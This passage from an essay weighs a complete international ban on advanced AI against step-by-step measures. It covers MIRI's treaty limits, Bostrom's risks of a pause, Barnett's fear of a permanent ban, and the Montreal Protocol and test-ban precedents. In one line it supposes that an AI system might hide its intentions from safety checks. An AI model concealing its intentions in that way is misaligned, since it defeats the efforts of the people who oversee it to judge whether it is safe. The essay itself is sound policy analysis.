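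Even if the results showed fewer incidents, they would not establish that catastrophe had become less likely, because the rare failures that matter most may not appear in a few hundred runs. Evaluators inside the companies could provide better evidence by recording incidents and near misses during ordinary work, using the same method at every company for several years. Those records could show whether serious incidents were becoming rarer per hour of agent work, and whether the decline was enough to offset the growing number of agents and the greater damage each could do.

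## Do partial measures lead to a permanent solution or take its place?

The slowdowns of 2026 were all partial measures that may have lowered the hazard a little but did not end it. A partial measure can also change the exit rate by making governments more or less willing to go further. Most of the examples so far keep the exit rate fixed, which leaves out this effect. Whether partial measures raise or lower the exit rate is the main factual dispute between people who want a complete halt and people who want to reduce the risk step by step.

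### The case for a complete ban

In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed it because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though six months would be better than nothing. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and wanted governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it.

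At the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people deserve to hear honestly what survival would take. He writes that such a large demand can succeed only if policymakers realise that doing what is politically easy will kill their own children. If he is right, asking for less could make the full demand harder to win, because listeners may conclude that the danger is moderate. He did not claim, however, that a short pause would do harm.

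Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure for it and on research into better methods. They published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* alongside the book as an illustration of what governments could sign. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out a similar plan, led by the United States and China. Its main rules are:

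- Nobody may use more than 10^24 computing operations to train a system, and anyone who uses more than 10^22 needs approval.
- Owners of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in monitored facilities.
- Researchers may not develop better methods for general AI, but they may work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the permitted amount of computing to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. A chip cluster small enough to escape monitoring would take about four years to reach the limit if it ran continuously at half its maximum speed.

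MIRI's team argues that a less complete halt would not last. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. If governments limited chips but not research, better methods would steadily weaken the limit, until inspectors had to worry about home computers.

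These are reasons to think that a partial halt leaves a hazard behind, but they do not show that it makes a complete halt less likely. In a note to the draft treaty, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking smaller steps first, though their reason is lack of time. They think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

MIRI's team is more flexible. It thinks a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. Because governments are not yet willing to sign the full agreement, the team has also designed a version they could adopt in stages.

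### What would end the ban?

Supporters of the ban don't want it to last for ever. MIRI's team suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have solved such problems reliably for years and experts agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse. A single project under international monitoring would then go ahead cautiously. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that it would be great to build a superintelligence people could steer to good ends, because it could bring abundance that might otherwise be impossible.

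Yudkowsky and Soares place most hope in making people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that today's alignment researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who believed they knew how to make gold. They think researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own errors, and a large number of them working for years or decades might solve alignment.

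They are unsure that enhancing human intelligence would work, and want humanity to explore other routes too. They also think enhancement could not succeed during a race between AI companies, so the ban has to come first. They say people who object to enhancement can still support the ban and argue about enhancement later.

Such a ban would have to last only until the research succeeded, not for the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues require. But even a few decades is a long time for an international agreement. If the research took 50 years and the ban had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 61% chance of lasting long enough. If the yearly chance of collapse were 3%, that would fall to about 22%.

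### The case for going step by step

Incrementalists start with what companies and governments might accept now. Amodei's pacing plan, for instance, begins with outside evaluators and ends with global agreements. Small cuts in risk can add up, and early cuts make later ones more valuable, as in the example of the ten developers.

The more important claim for modest measures is that they create the institutions and evidence that stronger ones need. Evaluators who work inside AI companies may find dangers that persuade a government to act. A government that has never counted its AI chips can't assure another government that they are idle. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a treaty proposal, asks whether a treaty would prevent the danger and whether countries could verify that others were complying. Countries can't verify compliance without inspectors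 and technical tools.

MIRI largely agrees with the incrementalists on this point. According to openparliament.ca, Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world lacks both the political will to stop AI development and the means to verify that countries have stopped. He wants governments to build an "off-switch", meaning the technical, institutional and legal ability to stop, before they decide whether to use it. The staged version of MIRI's agreement also starts with transparency and confidence-building, as many arms-control agreements have.

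The two sides also disagree about which message persuades people. *Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that incrementalists want to keep good relations with universities, industry and government, which prefer moderate and cautious people. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone stated the danger plainly. According to the review, each side says what it believes and also thinks its message is more persuasive.

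### When a lower hazard is not worth it

A partial measure's effect on the chance of a later ban can matter more than how much it cuts the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and the exit rate is 5% a year, made up of a 2.5% chance that people solve alignment and a 2.5% chance that governments agree on a lasting ban. Without any partial measure, the chance of a safe end is 33%. The table shows how a permanent partial measure changes that chance.

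| Effect on the yearly chance of a ban | Measure halves the hazard | Measure cuts the hazard by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, to 5% | 60% | 45% |
| Stays at 2.5% | 50% | 36% |
| Halves, to 1.25% | 43% | 29% |
| Falls to zero | 33% | 22% |

Only the ratio of the exit rate to the hazard matters, so a measure helps if

proportional cut in the hazard > proportional fall in the exit rate

A ban makes up half of the exit rate here, so a measure that cuts the hazard by 10% does harm if it makes a ban more than 20% less likely. If a ban were the only exit, the measure would do harm if it made a ban more than 10% less likely. The all-or-nothing objection therefore applies most strongly to weak measures, and people who expect little from alignment research have the most reason to worry about it.

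A measure can also be valuable without lowering the hazard. A register of AI chips would not prevent a catastrophe by itself. But if it raised the yearly chance of a ban from 2.5% to 3.5%, the chance of a safe end would rise from 33% to 37.5%. Cutting the hazard by a sixth would have the same effect.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Earlier sections covered two of them, overhang and longer exposure to other dangers.

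Several of the others would make people less willing to act later. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If a campaign for a pause fails and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. A campaign could also produce extremists, or lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers and play down the risk.

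Other items on the list would keep the hazard high or raise it:

- **Safety theatre.** Companies spend their time complying with badly designed rules that do nothing about the real dangers.
- **Work driven elsewhere.** Development moves to less careful companies, less cooperative countries or secret projects.
- **Military exemptions.** A pause that exempts national security shifts AI work to the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses.
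- **Rivalry and cheating.** The campaign convinces governments that AI is strategically important, or an agreement breaks down in accusations of cheating.

A pause could also have bad effects even if everyone obeyed it. It might cause a recession that made politics more hostile, or require an enforcement system that governments later used for oppression. A pause meant to be short might become permanent, so that people never got the benefits of superintelligence.

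The list does not favour either side of the dispute. Safety theatre, displacement and military exemptions are mainly risks of partial measures, since a complete ban that everyone obeyed would avoid them. Oppressive enforcement and accidental permanence are mainly risks of a complete ban.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause alone while it stays ahead, partly because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. MIRI objects to such a pause for that same reason. Bostrom thinks an international prohibition could avoid the problem of military exemptions, but would be the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. He adds that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by bringing more money to safety research as a milder alternative.

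One commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was unlikely to be too early in 2026. The commenter also argued that cheating, displacement and useless rules would mean a pause had failed, so they are not objections to a successful one. The commenter saw no reason why controlling large data centres should require totalitarian rule, since governments already control nuclear material without it.

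The reply about failure is not enough, because people can only choose to attempt a pause, and the attempt may fail. But an attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. In the example above, a complete ban would raise the chance of a safe end by 67 percentage points. A campaign with a 10% chance of achieving the ban would be worthwhile unless failure lowered the chance of a safe end by more than about 7 points.

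### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Yudkowsky thought the proposed six-month pause was far too short. The researcher Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date.

Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could pass an indefinite ban openly, as many have done with human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary one. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium and then decided to give up nuclear power. Governments could also make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. His example was the United States, where building nuclear plants is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

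Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on certain genetic experiments did after 1974. Barnett thought an AI pause would be harder to lift, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. The risk of a sudden jump in capability would also grow as the pause went on, giving governments another reason to extend it.

Barnett was uncertain about a brief pause but opposed an indefinite one, largely because of how governments would have to enforce it. In 2023, 10^24 computing operations cost about $1 million, and the price of computing had been halving every two to three years. Even if a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, about a decade of progress could bring the price back down. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He agreed that this would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe,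 but did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

One critic replied that governments would abandon a pause rather than accept a police state, so campaigning for a pause would add little to the risk of tyranny. The critic added that a pause could be useful without being indefinite. Another wanted permanent restrictions on dangerous systems, but would allow specific kinds of AI once experts concluded they were safe. That would freeze the technology less than Barnett feared, but it would not answer his question of how anyone could establish that a system was safe.

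MIRI's team agrees with Barnett that cheaper computing and better methods would eventually make a limit on chips ineffective, so it would restrict research too. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research it wants to stop. Monitoring them would be seriously intrusive, but much less so than monitoring everyone. But if the restrictions on research failed, Barnett would have much more reason to worry about ever wider surveillance.

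Barnett's prediction is unwelcome for people who want advanced AI soon but encouraging for those who want a lasting ban. Even a 10% chance that a short pause becomes a lasting ban would raise the chance of a safe end from 33% to 40%, assuming the pause otherwise ends with the hazard and the exit rate unchanged. A lasting ban would also give up the medical and economic progress that a safe AI might have brought, which Barnett considers a major loss.

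### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer. Richer countries were to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Halving use could not have solved the problem, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists estimated that a cut of about 85% was needed just to stop their concentration from rising.

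The partial cut led to a nearly complete one. Three years after agreeing to the partial cut, governments agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for richer countries. Poorer countries had until 2010.

The treaty's design probably helped. Governments had to review the limits against new evidence at least every four years. They could vote to tighten limits on gases the treaty already covered, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay to comply.

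But governments might have phased out CFCs even without first agreeing to a partial cut. Around the time of that agreement, scientists found strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs, and companies were developing substitutes.

The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing, and the international agreement came nine years later. So even for the same gases, partial measures differed in how quickly they led to stronger ones.

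### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had first tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year to check whether suspicious tremors came from explosions, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the agreement left out underground tests.

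Nuclear testing moved underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty. More than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after that. To win American military leaders' support for the treaty, President Kennedy's government promised to continue testing underground on a large scale.

It also removed the most visible harm. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and as it declined, so did much of the pressure for a complete ban. Governments did not open a comprehensive treaty for signature until 1996. It has still not entered into force because, of the 44 countries that must ratify it, eight have not and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

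A complete ban was not available in 1963 because the dispute over inspections had already blocked it. At most, the partial treaty took the place of a complete ban that might have followed some years later. Most testing eventually stopped without a complete ban in force. The United States carried out its last test explosion in 1992, and in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested.

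### Why did one grow and the other stall?

One possible explanation is that the damage to the ozone layer was still visible and getting worse after 1987, which gave governments a reason to go further. After 1963 the fallout was mostly gone, but the arms race continued where few people could see it.

If this explanation is right, AI measures that prevent visible accidents without making systems better aligned, such as OpenAI's repairs in September, could turn out like the test ban. Fewer alarming incidents might weaken the case for stronger limits. Requiring companies to publish incidents and near misses would reduce this risk, because the public could still see the danger.

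Rules that are easy to tighten could also help, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Under the draft treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares published, the head of a new international agency could change the limit on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. A weaker agreement could include the same procedure and start with a much higher limit.

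### Anthropic's pause pledge

A partial commitment can also weaken. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

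Supporters of a complete ban can point out that the promise did not hold under competition, which is when people would need it most. If no company has a significant lead, the new policy could allow every company to continue. Incrementalists can reply that the mistake was to rely on a promise that bound only one company, which could rewrite it alone. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, bound competitors too and penalised countries that stayed out.

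Anthropic continued to show restraint after dropping the pledge. Later that year it delayed its next model and called for legal limits on every leading company. The old pledge may have made these steps easier by getting people used to the idea of a pause, or Anthropic may have taken them only because of the summer's incidents. Ten months of one company's behaviour isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

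### How far do these cases reach?

The two treaties show that governments can tighten a partial limit within a few years or leave it in place for decades. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the partial step, so even the successful case doesn't establish that the partial step made the complete one more likely.

Two cases are also weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs. Suppose someone starts with no idea what share of partial measures lead to complete ones, and treats these as two random examples, one success and one failure. They should think the share could easily be anywhere between 14% and 86%. But the examples are not random, because people remember them for how different their outcomes were.

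Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a modest cost, but a country that gives up superintelligence may have no substitute for it. Nuclear weapons are closer to superintelligence in strategic value, which is one reason to take the test ban more seriously as a warning. But governments kept their existing weapons when they limited tests, so they gave up less than a ban on superintelligence would require.

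A violation could also do more harm under an agreement on superintelligence than under the ban on CFCs. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer's recovery continued with only a small delay. An agreement on superintelligence might not survive a single violation that went unnoticed for five years, so its inspectors would have to detect violations much faster from the beginning. That need for speed is the strongest practical reason to start building ways to verify compliance before governments agree on a complete ban.
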